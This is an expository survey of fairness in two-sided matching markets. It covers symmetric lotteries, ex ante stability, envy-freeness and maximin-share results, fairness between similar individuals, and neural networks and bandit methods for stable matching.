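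A lottery over matchings satisfies full symmetry if relabelling the people in the input relabels them in the lottery and changes nothing else. In Example 2, choosing between the two stable matchings with a fair coin satisfies full symmetry. Exchanging the sides swaps the two matchings, but each still has a probability of one half.

The same idea works for every profile and every market size. A planner can toss a coin to decide which side proposes, then run deferred acceptance. This procedure doesn't depend on anyone's number or on which side has which letter, and it always produces a stable matching. A planner who also cares about the worst-off can draw at random from the stable matchings that minimize the worst rank anyone gives their partner. This satisfies full symmetry, stability and the relaxed version of maximin optimality, while no rule that returns a single matching can satisfy all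 three.

A lottery over stable matchings leaves one conflict unresolved. The earlier profile that gives a2 and b2 their last choices has only one stable matching, so the lottery must select it and can't satisfy the original maximin axiom there.

So far, "stable" has meant that every matching the lottery might pick is stable, which economists call ex post stability. A stricter condition, ex ante stability, applies to the lottery as a whole. *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching* (Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a lottery by the probability rᵢⱼ that it matches aᵢ with bⱼ. With complete rankings, the lottery is ex ante stable if there is no pair aᵢ and bⱼ who each prefer the other to some partner they have a positive probability of getting.

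The coin flip in Example 2 meets this condition. Everyone gets their first or second choice, so a1 could only complain about missing its first choice, b2. But b2 ranks a1 second and never gets anyone it ranks lower.

In Example 1, a coin flip between the two extreme matchings fails. It matches a1 with b1 or b3, and b2 with a2 or a3. Although a1 prefers b2 to b3 and b2 prefers a1 to a2, the lottery never matches them with each other.

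a1 and b2 have this complaint even though they are never both unlucky at the same time. When a1 gets b3, b2 has its first choice, and when b2 gets a2, a1 has theirs. The complaint is easier to understand if we treat the probabilities as shares of a working week. a1 would work half the week for b1 and half for b3, and b2 would employ a2 for one half and a3 for the other. a1 and b2 could then both gain if a1 worked an hour less for b3, b2 employed a2 for an hour less, and they spent that hour together. In a one-off draw, they would trade probabilities instead of hours, and both would want to do so however much they dislike risk.

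Han (2024), in *A theory of fair random allocation under priorities*, finds a similar problem in allocating objects such as school places. Breaking priority ties by lottery and then running a deterministic procedure usually gives a result that is both unfair and inefficient ex ante.

Rotations explain why the coin works in Example 2, where the two stable matchings are one rotation apart, but fails in Example 1, where the extremes are two apart. A coin toss between the matchings before and after a single rotation is always ex ante stable. Suppose a1 moves from b1 down to b3. Apart from b1, a1 could only regret missing the people between b1 and b3 on a1's list. None of them wants a1, because b3 is the first person below b1 who prefers a1 to their old partner. b1 wouldn't leave for a1 either, because b1 never gets a partner worse than a1. The same argument holds if several rotations are available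 at once and one toss decides them all.

This leads to a lottery that is fully symmetric and ex ante stable for every profile. For each rotation, the rule compares the length of the longest chain of rotations that must come before it with the length of the longest chain that must come after it. It performs the rotation if the chain before is shorter and leaves it out if the chain before is longer. A single coin toss decides whether to perform all the rotations with equal lengths or none of them. No rotation left to the coin depends on another, so they are all available at once. Looking at the market from side B reverses the rotations and their order, which turns "before" into "after" and leaves the lottery unchanged. The rule returns the middle matching with certainty in Example 1 and the coin toss in Example 2. It runs in polynomial time because the rotations and their order are quick to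 find.

That lottery uses only the structure of the stable matchings, so it doesn't guarantee equal totals. In the five-person market it performs S and leaves out T, and a coin toss decides whether it performs R. The sums are either 9 and 17 or 11 and 14, and side A does better in both cases.

### Is a fair chance a fair result?

Klaus and Klijn call a random rule procedurally fair if everyone has the same chance of moving at each point. Employment by lotto and the random order mechanism both meet this definition. In employment by lotto, each person drawn in the lottery narrows down the stable matchings. In the random order mechanism, people enter an empty room one at a time in random order. Each newcomer takes the best willing partner in the room, and anyone who loses a partner looks for another in the same way until the matching in the room is stable.

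Like employment by lotto, the random order mechanism never chooses the compromise in Example 1. A variation based on work by Antonio Romero-Medina limits each person's options and always chooses the compromise. But both mechanisms can favor one side. Klaus and Klijn take the smallest conflict and add a3 and b3, who rank each other first and so always end up together. Employment by lotto still gives each side its first choices half the time. Under the random order mechanism, the chance that B gets its first choices rises to 7/12, only because of where the other four people rank a3 and b3. Under Romero-Medina's version, B gets its first choices every time.

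This does not violate the axioms about labels, because adding the pair makes the two sides' rankings differ. But it shows that giving everyone an equal chance of moving first does not guarantee them an equal chance of doing well.

Even when everyone has equal chances, the draw can leave half the people with their last choice when a compromise would have given everyone their second choice. Klaus and Klijn reply with Rawls's remark about fair bets, which illustrates pure procedural justice. But Rawls applied that idea only where "there is no independent criterion for the right result". Example 1 has such a criterion, and most of the measures above agree on the right result.

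In a large market, tossing a coin between the two extreme matchings can give both sides a worse expected result than a compromise. With 1,000 people a side and random rankings, the coin toss would give each side, on average, about its 72nd choice in expectation. A compromise near the 32nd choice would be better for both sides, at least if each place in the ranking matters equally.

The reply does work in Example 2. The two stable matchings are mirror images, nobody has a better claim than their counterpart on the other side, and there is no stable matching in between. One side will still do worse after the toss, but its members get their second choices, whereas the only matching that satisfies full symmetry gives all six people their last. All six would therefore prefer the coin toss, including those who go on to lose it. So a planner has good reason to look for a compromise first and draw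 lots only among the matchings that remain tied.

A lottery in which a whole side wins or loses together is still somewhat uncomfortable. In Example 2, the expected difference between the sides is zero, but the actual difference is always three places. If a clearinghouse for doctors tossed a coin every year, a hospital that hires every year would win about half the time, and its good and bad years would roughly cancel out. But most doctors go through the match only once, so they would have no later toss to offset a loss.

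## Do other definitions of fairness escape the problem?

Gender indifference and the sex-equality cost both compare applicants with employers. But a doctor who dislikes their job is more likely to compare it with another doctor's job than with how well the hospitals did. Several definitions of fairness are based on comparisons between people on the same side.

### Freedom from envy

A matching is envy-free if nobody prefers the partner of another person on their own side. This rules out more envy than stability does, because stability rules out only justified envy, where the employer would also prefer the change. An envy-free matching cannot leave a1 envying a2, even if a2's employer prefers a2 to a1.

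Envy-free matchings rarely exist. If a1 and a2 both rank b1 first, whichever of them doesn't get b1 envies whoever does. When the sides are equal in size and everyone has a partner, anyone without their first choice envies the person on their side who has it. An envy-free matching must therefore give everyone their first choice. With three people a side and every profile equally likely, such a matching exists in about 1 market in 122. Neither Example 1 nor Example 2 has one.

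If people may stay single, leaving everyone unmatched removes all envy but helps nobody. Klaus (2009), in *Fair marriages*, therefore calls an allocation fair if it is both envy-free and efficient (Pareto optimal).

Money often solves this problem when people are dividing objects. Suppose two flatmates both want the larger room, which is worth 100 more than the smaller one to the first flatmate and 60 more to the second. If the first takes it and pays the second anything between 30 and 50, neither would prefer the other's room and payment. *Market Mechanisms for Fair Allocation of Indivisible Objects and Money* (Ünver, 2007) describes price-adjustment procedures that always reach an envy-free and efficient allocation of this kind. But Klaus proved that in some two-sided markets, where partners take the place of objects, no amount of money can guarantee a fair allocation.

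The smallest conflict, with two people on each side, shows how this can happen. Suppose we choose the matching that gives both employers their first choice and both applicants their last, with any payments we like. If one applicant receives less money, that applicant envies the other's partner and payment. If they receive the same amount, they envy each other. The other matching fails for the same reason among the employers. In the flat example, a price could prevent envy because one person wanted the larger room more. Here both applicants want to swap partners, and no payment between them can remove the envy of both.

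More generally, suppose everyone values partners in money. Payments can remove envy within side A only if the matching gives A the highest possible total value. Otherwise, some rearrangement of partners would raise that total, but adding up the no-envy conditions for everyone who moves cancels the payments and implies that the total cannot rise. Removing envy within side B likewise requires the matching to give B its highest possible total. If all the valuations are independent random draws from one distribution, the same matching meets both requirements with probability 1/n!, where n is the number of people on each side. That is 1 in 6 with three people a side and 1 in 120 with five.

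A weaker definition may be more practical. *A New Relaxation of Fairness in Two-Sided Matching Respecting Acquaintance Relationships* (2025) counts a student's envy only when it is directed at an acquaintance, assuming that envy of strangers matters less. It studies which acquaintance networks and school preferences allow an efficient matching under this definition.

### Several partners each

*Two-Sided Matching Meets Fair Division* (Freeman, Micha and Shah, 2021) weakens envy-freeness in another way, using an idea from fair division, the study of how to share out goods. Each person can have several partners, as when students take several courses and each course admits several students. A person's utility is the sum of what their partners are worth to them. A matching is envy-free up to one partner if, whenever you envy someone on your side, there is one partner they could lose that would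 end your envy. Double envy-freeness up to one match, or DEF1, requires this on both sides at once.

Utilities are often unknown. To guarantee DEF1 from rankings alone, a matching has to meet a stricter test: for every k, anyone else on your side may have at most one more of your top k choices than you do.

Suppose there are five applicants and five employers, each applicant takes two part-time jobs, and each employer has two vacancies. All applicants rank the employers b1, b2, b3, b4, b5, and all employers rank the applicants a1, a2, a3, a4, a5. The applicants take turns choosing the best employer with a vacancy, then go round again in the same order. This keeps envy among the applicants within the limit, but the result for the employers depends on the order in which the applicants choose.

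| Employer | Staff if the order is a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 | Staff if the order is a1, a3, a5, a2, a4 |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | a1, a2 | a1, a3 |
| b2 | a3, a4 | a2, a5 |
| b3 | a1, a5 | a1, a4 |
| b4 | a2, a3 | a3, a5 |
| b5 | a4, a5 | a2, a4 |

With the first order, b1 gets both of the top two applicants and b2 gets neither. If a2 is worth more to b2 than a3 and a4 together, b2 would still envy b1 after b1 lost a1. The second order passes the test for everyone. Freeman and colleagues proved that when everyone on each side agrees about the other side, a matching that passes for everyone always exists and is quick to find, provided the two sides have the same total number of places to fill.

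Such a matching need not be stable. With the second order, a1 and b2 block the matching, because a1 would rather work for b2 than b3, and b2 would rather have a1 than a5.

The guarantee breaks down when one side's members disagree. If the sides are equal in size and everyone has two partners, it is enough for one side to agree. With three or more partners each, it isn't. The smallest market in their proof has 12 people on each side with three partners each. All applicants rank the employers from b1 to b12, but the employers differ in their top four:

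- b1 to b4 rank a1, a2, a3, a4 first, in that order.
- b5 to b8 rank a1, a2, a5, a6 first.
- b9 to b12 rank a3, a4, a5, a6 first.

The first four employers have 12 places between them. Each applicant must get exactly one of these places, because otherwise one applicant would have two of the best four employers and another would have none. The same then holds for b5 to b8 and for b9 to b12. On the other side, each employer must get exactly one of its own top four applicants.

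The employer among b1 to b4 that hires a5 also hires one of a1 to a4. If that is a1 or a2, the employer has two of the three applicants that b5 to b8 rank highest, but whichever of b5 to b8 hires a6 has none of those three, so the matching fails the test. If it is a3 or a4, the matching fails in the same way for whichever of b9 to b12 hires a6. So no matching that fills every place passes. This rules out a guarantee based on rankings, but DEF1 might still be possible for particular utilities.

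### A fair share of the other side

Freeman and colleagues also considered maximin shares. Your maximin share is the most utility you could guarantee yourself if you chose the whole matching but then received the set of partners you value least among those assigned to people on your side. A matching is doubly fair in this sense if everyone on both sides gets at least their maximin share.

If both sides are the same size, each participant has two partners, and everyone on the same side has the same preferences, there is a matching that provides both maximin shares and DEF1. When each side has an even number of participants, this matching gives a1 the best and worst employers, a2 the second best and second worst, and so on.

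With three partners each, even maximin shares alone can be impossible. Suppose there are seven people on each side, and everyone values the people opposite at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Everyone's maximin share is 9, a seventh of the total of 63. Apart from renaming the applicants, only one matching gives every applicant exactly 9:

- a1 and a2 each get b1, b5 and b6.
- a3 gets b1, b4 and b7.
- a4 and a5 each get b2, b3 and b7.
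- a6 gets b2, b4 and b6.
- a7 gets b3, b4 and b5.

b1 and b5 both employ a1 and a2, but b1's third employee is a3 and b5's is a7. They can't both get 9, and since the employers' total is also 63, at least one employer gets 8 or less.

DEF1 and the maximin share also conflict as the number of partners grows. When people on the same side have identical utilities and everyone has ten partners, a full matching that passes the ranking test for DEF1 gives everyone at least a tenth of their maximin share. In some of these markets with 100 people a side, no such matching gives everyone more than a fifth of their maximin share.

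### What later work has added

When each member of one side has only one partner, envy-freeness up to one partner holds automatically for that side, because removing another member's only partner leaves nothing to envy. Later work has therefore combined it with a condition from matching theory. *Fair Division with Two-Sided Preferences* (Igarashi, Kawase and colleagues, 2022) studies assigning players to teams with envy-freeness up to one player among the teams and no justified envy among the players. It gives a market with two teams and four players where no assignment meets both conditions.

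In one example, two teams divide four players, who all prefer team 1. Team 1 values the players at 3, 3, 2 and 2, and team 2 values them at 1, 1, 0 and 0. Team 2 needs at least one of the two better players, or it would envy team 1 even after one player was removed from team 1. Team 1 then needs at least one of the weaker players, or it would envy team 2 in the same way. The matching is therefore unstable, because the better player on team 2 would rather be on team 1, and team 1 would rather have that player than the weaker one. *On Achieving Leximin Fairness and Stability in Many-to-One Matchings* likewise reports college markets where no stable matching is envy-free up to one student for the colleges.

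*Two-Sided Fairness in Many-to-One Matching* (Igarashi, Kamiyama and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by not counting a team's envy over players who strictly prefer the team they are on. Then an assignment that is fair to both sides always exists, even with ties. The paper's algorithm also keeps the teams within one player of each other in size, produces a Pareto-optimal result, and ensures that no group of players can all gain by lying.

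In the example, however, team 1 gets both better players and team 2 gets two players it values at zero. The definition counts this as fair because the better players didn't want to join team 2. When there are no ties in anyone's rankings, the algorithm gives the same result as deferred acceptance with the players proposing.

Other extensions change the setting. *Almost Envy-free Repeated Matching in Two-sided Markets* (2020) studies people who are matched repeatedly. It guarantees envy-freeness up to one match on both sides when each possible pair suits either both people or neither, and gives negative results for more general preferences. *Fairness and Efficiency in Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2025) aims for high welfare on one side and limited envy on the other, and is motivated by the assignment of teaching assistants to courses. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal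 Recommender Systems* (2026) adapts fair division to dating platforms, where users receive ranked recommendations and then decide whom to approach.

### Similar people, similar chances

The definitions so far treat all envy within a side alike, or excuse it according to what the other side wants. Karni, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings*, instead consider how similar the person who envies is to the person envied. They assume a measure of the distance between any two applicants, from 0 for people with equal claims to 1 for people who need not be treated alike. Someone has to supply this measure, and one learned from biased data could be wrong.

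Similar applicants may want different jobs, so giving them identical chances would be wasteful. The definition that Karni and colleagues use, preference-informed individual fairness, allows for this. Let π(i) be the lottery over employers that applicant i faces. For any two applicants i and j at distance d(i, j), there must be some lottery p such that

- p differs from π(j) by at most d(i, j), where the difference is half the sum of the gaps between the two lotteries' probabilities for each employer;
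- for every k, π(i) gives i at least as high a chance of a top-k choice as p does.

The existence result covers the case where every distance between applicants is 0 or 1, so that applicants fall into groups of equals. Within a group, fairness requires that, for every k, each applicant has at least as good a chance of getting one of their top k choices as anyone else in the group has of getting one of those same choices. This requires a lottery, because two equals may want the same job.

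The matching can be unfair even if every employer is fair. Suppose each employer ranks the groups and orders the members of each group by a fair draw, and deferred acceptance then uses the resulting rankings. In the following market, a1 and a2 are equals and a3 belongs to another group.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
| a2 | b1 | b3 | b2 |
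| a3 | b3 | b1 | b2 |

b1 ranks a3 above the other two, and b3 ranks a3 below them. When the applicants propose, a1 and a2 both apply to b1, which picks one by its draw, and a3 applies to b3.

If a2 wins the draw, a1 goes to b2 and the procedure ends. If a1 wins, a2 applies to b3, which drops a3. Then a3 applies to b1, which drops a1, and a1 again goes to b2. So a2 gets b1 half the time, while a1 never does. The draw at b1 is fair, but when a1 wins it, the rejections that follow make a1 lose b1.

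a1 might not mind, because the alternative is an even chance of b1 and b3, a first and a last choice, instead of b2 for certain. The definition still counts this as unfair, since some people in a1's place would prefer the gamble. Karni and colleagues also give a market where the employers propose and the complaint is beyond doubt. One applicant gets their first or third choice with equal probability, while an equal gets either of the two jobs that this applicant likes best.

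### A lottery that is fair and stable, and what it costs

Karni and colleagues call a lottery stable if it never produces a matching in which an applicant and an employer would both rather have each other, unless the employer already has one of the applicant's equals. They proved that when the distances are all 0 or 1 and employers are fair in the strict sense above, an algorithm can always find a lottery that is fair and as close to stable as desired.

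The algorithm resembles deferred acceptance but moves probabilities instead of people. In the version where applicants propose, each applicant starts with a probability of 1 to offer. An employer accepts from its favourite group first and divides the probability it accepts evenly within the group, unless some members have offered less. Applicants then offer any rejected probability to the next employer on their lists.

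In the example, b1 first accepts ½ from each of a1 and a2. a2 offers its rejected ½ to b3, which makes room by rejecting ½ from a3. a3 offers that ½ to b1, which cuts a1 and a2 to ¼ each. Each later cycle halves their shares with b1 again, so the process approaches but never reaches the matching of a1 with b2, a2 with b3 and a3 with b1.

The algorithm therefore stops when the remaining free probability is below a chosen limit τ. If employers propose, the result is exactly fair and contains a blocking pair with probability at most τ. If applicants propose, both properties hold only approximately. The running time grows polynomially in 1/τ.

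The fair result leaves two applicants worse off and none better off. a1 gets b2 with or without the correction, but a2 loses an even chance of b1 and a3 loses an even chance of b3. On the other side, b1 and b3 both do better. No stable matching gives b1 to a1, so a fair and stable lottery can't give b1 to a2 either. This is levelling down, because the lottery removes an inequality between two applicants by taking a chance away from one of them. Someone who cares mainly about the applicants' welfare might reasonably prefer the unfair procedure.

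Karni and colleagues showed that the applicant-proposing version isn't optimal for applicants in general, and left open whether people can gain by lying. They also found barriers when their assumptions don't hold. For example, suppose a1 and a2 are equals, as are a3 and a4, but employer b1 ranks them a2, a3, a1, a4. If all four want b1 most, it should split its place evenly between a1 and a2, because a2 is its favourite and fairness requires it to include a1. If only a1 and a3 are available, it should hire a3.

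When b1 has heard from only a1 and a3, it can't tell whether a2 will apply later, so it can't know how much probability to accept from a1. The same difficulty can arise with distances between 0 and 1, even if employers' preferences meet a fairness condition. These results rule out algorithms that build the matching through successive offers and final rejections, but they don't prove that no fair and stable lottery exists.

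### Which failures share a cause with the 1989 theorem?

The theorem of Masarani and Gokturk combines a conflict over labels with a conflict between stability and the worst-off person. A lottery can avoid the conflict over labels, as it can when equals compete for one job. Suppose a1 and a2 have the same rankings and every employer is indifferent between them. Swapping their names leaves the market unchanged but changes every matching in which both have jobs. A rule that always returns a single such matching must therefore use their names, just as a stable rule must use the letters A and B in Example 2.

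Klaus's theorem is related to the label conflict, because the smallest conflict sets the two sides' interests against each other. But her result doesn't depend on exact symmetry, so the problem is far more common. With random valuations, payments fail to restore fairness in 5 out of 6 markets with three people on each side. In the smallest conflict, tossing a coin gives everyone on a side the same chances, so there is no envy before the toss. After the toss, the two members of one side envy each other.

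The two-team example is closer to the conflict between stability and maximin optimality. In the 1989 version, a1 and b1 insist on each other and leave a2 and b2 with their last choices. In the two-team example, the better players and team 1 want each other, and team 2 has to take whoever is left. A lottery doesn't help in either case, because it would have to include matchings that someone could justifiably object to.

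The other failures have different causes. In the markets with 12 and seven people a side, fairness fails because each person must have a whole number of partners, and an arrangement that is even enough for one side is too uneven for the other. This failure involves neither stability nor an exchange of the sides. The unfairness that Karni and colleagues found in deferred acceptance comes from the procedure, since another procedure can remove it.

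The definitions that can be met also do not determine which side should do better. If no two applicants are similar, Karni and colleagues' algorithms reduce to deferred acceptance, and the proposing side keeps its full advantage. When each person has one partner, DEF1 permits every matching. In Example 1, both definitions therefore accept both the matching that gives everyone in B their last choice and the one that gives all six people their second choice.

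## How do neural networks learn to match, and how well do they do it?

A designer can define what counts as a bad matching and train a neural network to avoid it, instead of writing a matching procedure. The trained network, called a learned matcher, turns preferences into a matching. In small markets, learned matchers have equalled the best conventional algorithms at balancing the two sides, but some of their matchings are unstable. Deferred acceptance, by contrast, guarantees stability in a market of any size.

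### Scores in, probabilities out

The input is usually a table of scores for each side. Ravindranath and colleagues space the scores evenly, so with three people to rank, a first choice scores 1, a second choice 2/3 and a third choice 1/3. The network combines these scores through several layers of adjustable weights and returns the probability rᵢⱼ that it matches each aᵢ with each bⱼ.

During training, the network is run on many random markets. Each output is given a penalty, and the weights are changed slightly in the direction that lowers it. The network outputs probabilities because even a small change in the weights always shifts them a little. The same change would usually leave a definite matching unchanged, so there would be no way to tell which direction to adjust the weights. Training doesn't require correct answers, because the rankings are enough to calculate the penalty for each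 output.

The usual penalty for instability goes back to a 2019 Harvard bachelor's thesis by Shira Li, who tried it on markets with five people a side. Let uᵢⱼ be the score that aᵢ gives bⱼ, and vᵢⱼ the score that bⱼ gives aᵢ. If everyone prefers having a partner to staying single, the penalty for the pair aᵢ and bⱼ is

[Σₖ rᵢₖ · max(uᵢⱼ − uᵢₖ, 0)] × [Σₖ rₖⱼ · max(vᵢⱼ − vₖⱼ, 0)].

The first bracket is aᵢ's expected envy, meaning how much better bⱼ is, on average, than the worse partners aᵢ might get. The second is the same quantity for bⱼ.

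In Example 1, a coin toss between the two extreme matchings gives a1 either b1 or b3, and gives b2 either a2 or a3. a1 gives b2 a score of 2/3, which is less than b1's score but 1/3 more than b3's. Only the b3 outcome contributes to the first bracket, which is ½ × 1/3 = 1/6. b2 likewise gives a1 a lower score than a3 but 1/3 more than a2, so the second bracket is also 1/6. The penalty for the pair a1–b2 is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The pairs a2–b3 and a3–b1 have the same penalty and the other six have none, so the total is 1/12.

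The formula multiplies the two brackets because a pair is a problem only if both people want to be matched with each other more often. For example, a1 would like to be matched with b1 more often, but b1 ranks a1 last, so the product for that pair is zero. The total is zero exactly when the lottery is ex ante stable.

In Example 1, all three stable matchings have a total of zero, so the penalty doesn't distinguish the compromise from the two matchings that give a whole side its last choices. A designer who wants balance between the sides has to add a separate penalty for imbalance.

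### Trading stability for honesty

In 2021, Ravindranath and colleagues used this method to explore the conflict between stability and honesty in Roth's theorem of 1982. Their second penalty measures what people can gain by lying. For each person, it is the largest amount by which any false ranking could raise their chance of getting one of their top k choices, for any k. Each network minimised

λ × instability + (1 − λ) × gain from lying,

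and they trained a separate network for each of several values of λ between 0 and 1.

The markets had four workers and four firms, some of whom would rather stay unmatched than accept certain partners. The network produces two tables of positive numbers. To keep the output valid, it scales one so each row adds up to 1 and the other so each column does, then takes the smaller number in each cell. The amount by which a row or column then falls short of 1 is that worker's or firm's chance of staying unmatched. Training used about 51 million random profiles and took 4.6 hours on one graphics processor, and the test used another 204,800 profiles.

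The two benchmarks were deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship. In the latter, all eight people take turns in random order, and anyone still free picks their favourite among the free people on the other side. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's ranking matters only on their own turn. But the person picked cannot refuse, so the result is often unstable. In one example with three people a side, a worker and a firm who rank each other first are matched only three-quarters of the time.

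A planner could trade stability against honesty by using a weighted coin to choose between deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship. The learned networks did substantially better than such mixtures. When preferences were mostly unrelated, some networks left people much less to gain from lying than deferred acceptance did, and were only very slightly less stable. When preferences were strongly correlated, some were much more stable than random serial dictatorship and left people only slightly more to gain from lying. The networks trained mainly for honesty gave people worse partners, on average, than random serial dictatorship did.

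These results show little about fairness between the sides. Neither penalty measures it, and Ravindranath and colleagues compared each network with whichever version of deferred acceptance gave participants less to gain from lying. A network could score well even if it gave the same side its best stable partners in every market.

The method is also hard to scale because training has to try every false ranking a participant could report. Someone who ranks four potential partners and the option of staying single has 120 possible rankings. With ten potential partners, there are about 40 million.

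### A network that uses the same weights for both sides

The network in the 2021 experiments applies different weights to each person's scores, so renaming people can change who is matched with whom. It also works for only one market size. WeaveNet, the network of Sone and colleagues, avoids both problems.

WeaveNet stores two short lists of numbers for every possible pair, one for each side. Each layer first joins the two lists, so that a1's numbers for b2 sit next to b2's numbers for a1. A small network called an encoder then processes all of a1's possible partners together. For each position in the list, it finds the largest value across those partners. It attaches these largest values to every partner's list so that the next step can compare each partner with the alternatives. The encoder uses the same weights for every person on both sides. After two layers, each pair's numbers can depend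 on everybody's ranking.

Because the two sides share an encoder, exchanging the two input tables transposes the output. The probability in row 1, column 2 moves to row 2, column 1, and so on. In symbols,

F(S_B, S_A) = F(S_A, S_B)ᵀ,

where S_A and S_B are the two sides' score tables. The table of probabilities therefore satisfies gender indifference. To get a definite matching, the program picks the largest entry in each row or column.

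Sone and colleagues trained the network with three penalties. The first pushes the output towards a valid one-to-one matching, the second is the instability penalty above, and the third is the gap between the two sides' average scores, which stands in for the sex-equality cost. Their weights were 1, 0.7 and 0.01, respectively. For the third weight, they tried 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and kept the smallest because it gave the most stable matchings.

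In Example 2, for instance, both stable matchings have a sex-equality cost of 3, while all four unstable ones have a cost of zero, including the one that gives all six people their last choice. If the weight on equality is high enough, an unstable matching has a lower total penalty than either stable one.

The table gives the average sex-equality cost in 1,000 test markets of each size, with all rankings equally likely.

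| Method | 30 people a side | 100 people a side |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, better of the two versions | 94.03 | 1,259.39 |
| Compensation chains | 40.87 | 194.65 |
| Algorithm for the minimum-regret and egalitarian goals | 35.52 | 153.35 |
| PowerBalance | 18.45 | 49.41 |
| WeaveNet | 16.07 | 68.36 |
| Share of WeaveNet's matchings that were stable | 98.1% | 89.4% |

With 30 people on each side, WeaveNet had the lowest average cost, but it beat PowerBalance, the best conventional algorithm, by less than a tenth of a place in the ranking per person. Both beat deferred acceptance by about two and a half places. WeaveNet's average also includes unstable matchings, which gives it an unfair advantage because the other two algorithms' matchings must be stable. When Sone and colleagues compared WeaveNet with PowerBalance market by market and counted every unstable matching as a loss,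 WeaveNet won 14.6 percent of the time, tied 72.3 percent and lost 13.1 percent. With 20 people on each side it did better, winning 25.9 percent and losing 6.8 percent.

With 100 people on each side, PowerBalance was clearly ahead. In 13.4 percent of these markets, WeaveNet's largest entries didn't form a one-to-one matching. Sone and colleagues repaired the output with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. This raised the share of stable matchings from 84.4 to 89.4 percent, but 5.6 percent of the matchings had three or more blocking pairs. Training for this size ran for 300,000 steps, at 111 hours per 200,000 steps.

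The network learns something general about matching, since even with five people a side, its 1.6 million training markets would cover only about 4 in every 100 billion possible ones, counting markets that differ only in people's names as the same. But with 25 people a side, a conventional method can find the exact answer by checking every stable matching, as in *Fair Stable Matching*.

WeaveNet may be more useful where no standard algorithm fits. A designer can change its goal by changing a penalty, and can train it together with a network that estimates preferences from video or text. A planner can also quickly check all n² pairs for a blocking pair and, if the matching is unstable, use a conventional algorithm for that market.

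### Telling the network which side is which

Sone and colleagues also built an asymmetric version of WeaveNet. It adds a label to the input, 1 for side A and 0 for side B, and rescales the numbers separately for each side. The sides still share the encoder, but the network can process them differently.

The asymmetric version helped when the two sides' preferences followed different patterns. In one test with 30 people a side, one side's rankings were uniformly random, while everyone on the other side preferred the same popular group. The symmetric version returned a stable matching in 81.5 percent of these markets, with an average sex-equality cost of 194.24. The asymmetric version returned one in 93.9 percent, with an average cost of 162.61. Deferred acceptance had a cost of 163.77 in the same markets, so most of the remaining gap between the two sides probably comes from their preferences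 rather than the network.

In markets modelled on ratings from the dating site LibimSeTi, the label made almost no difference. The cost was 21.16 for the symmetric version and 21.29 for the asymmetric version, and both returned stable matchings more than 98 percent of the time. A designer therefore loses little by leaving out the label when the two sides' preferences are similar.

### Menus that make honesty safe

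Some newer networks guarantee honesty by design. *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples* (Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) starts from serial dictatorship but uses a network to set the order of turns from public information about the people. The network learns from examples of good matchings, which is useful when a designer can recognise a good result but can't write down what makes it good. A person's reported ranking doesn't affect when they pick, so they can't gain by lying. The method works for any number of people and, in the paper's tests, predicted the example matchings better than the alternatives did. But it is still a serial dictatorship, so the people picked have no say and blocking pairs can remain.

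*MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, May 2026) deals with markets where stability may be impossible. It assigns students to schools that may exceed their planned capacity, provided that the total excess stays below a limit. The paper gives a simple example of how a limit on the whole system can rule out stability. There are two students and two schools, but only one student can get a place. Student 1 prefers school 2, student 2 prefers school 1, and each school gives priority to the student who likes it less. If student 1 goes to school 1, they could move to school 2 without breaking the limit, so the assignment is wasteful. If student 1 goes to school 2 instead, student 2 has priority there but no place anywhere, so student 2's envy is justified. The same two problems arise if student 2 gets the place.

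MenuNet gives each student a menu of probabilities, one for each school being open to them. The student gets the school they rank highest among those that turn out to be open. If their first choice is open with probability 0.5 and their second with probability 0.8, they get the first half the time and the second 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of the time.

The network calculates a student's menu from the schools' priorities and capacities and every other student's preferences, but not the student's own, so lying can't change the menu. Lying can't get the student a better school from the menu either. Moving a worse school directly above a better one can change the student's assignment only if both are on the menu, and any change gives the student the worse one.

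Sun and Yokoo measure each student's envy and waste, and penalise the average square, maximum and variance of these values during training so that the unavoidable instability doesn't fall on a few students. They tested markets with ten schools and between 100 and 2,000 students, with places planned for 60 percent of the students. The largest markets had 20,000 possible student–school pairs, twice as many as WeaveNet's markets with 100 people a side. Training for 1,000 students took about ten minutes on an Apple M4 Max processor and one minute on a graphics card.

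MenuNet produced less envy than random serial dictatorship and less waste than deferred acceptance, and it spread both more evenly. Students' average welfare was slightly lower than under either mechanism. The waste comparison somewhat favours MenuNet, because this version of deferred acceptance had to divide the extra places equally among the schools in advance, whether or not anyone wanted them. With 1,000 students, each school got five. Sun and Yokoo leave a comparison with more specialised strategyproof mechanisms to later work.

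The guarantee of honesty covers only students. The capacity limit applies to the expected number of students, so an actual draw can exceed it. If an administrator then moves students to fix this, the honesty guarantee may not cover the final assignment.

MenuNet's measure of envy is also weaker than the earlier product formula, because it compares each school with the student's average result. If the members of A in Example 1 were students, a1's average score under the coin toss would be 2/3, the same as the score of b2, so a1 would count as having no envy about b2. By this measure the whole lottery would have no envy or waste, although the lottery isn't ex ante stable and always gives one whole side its last choices.

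### Who pays for learning the preferences?

All these networks start from known preferences, but on a platform for short jobs, people may learn their preferences only by working together. Researchers usually study this as a bandit problem, in which someone has to try several options with uncertain rewards while losing as little as possible. The methods use statistical estimates and conventional matching algorithms, not neural networks.

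In the basic version, the applicants don't know their own preferences, but the employers know theirs. The platform chooses a matching in every round, and each applicant receives a reward that varies randomly around the employer's true value to them. An applicant's regret is the total reward they lose compared with always having a certain stable partner. *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025) distinguishes player-optimal regret, which compares against the applicant's best stable partner, from player-pessimal regret, which compares against the worst. In Example 1, an applicant who always gets their last choice has no player-pessimal regret, but their player-optimal regret grows by 2/3 every round.

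One approach is to let every applicant try every employer equally often, then run applicant-proposing deferred acceptance on the estimated rankings. After T rounds with K employers, player-optimal regret is at most proportional to K log(T)/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in value between any two employers for the same applicant. Halving this difference quadruples the bound.

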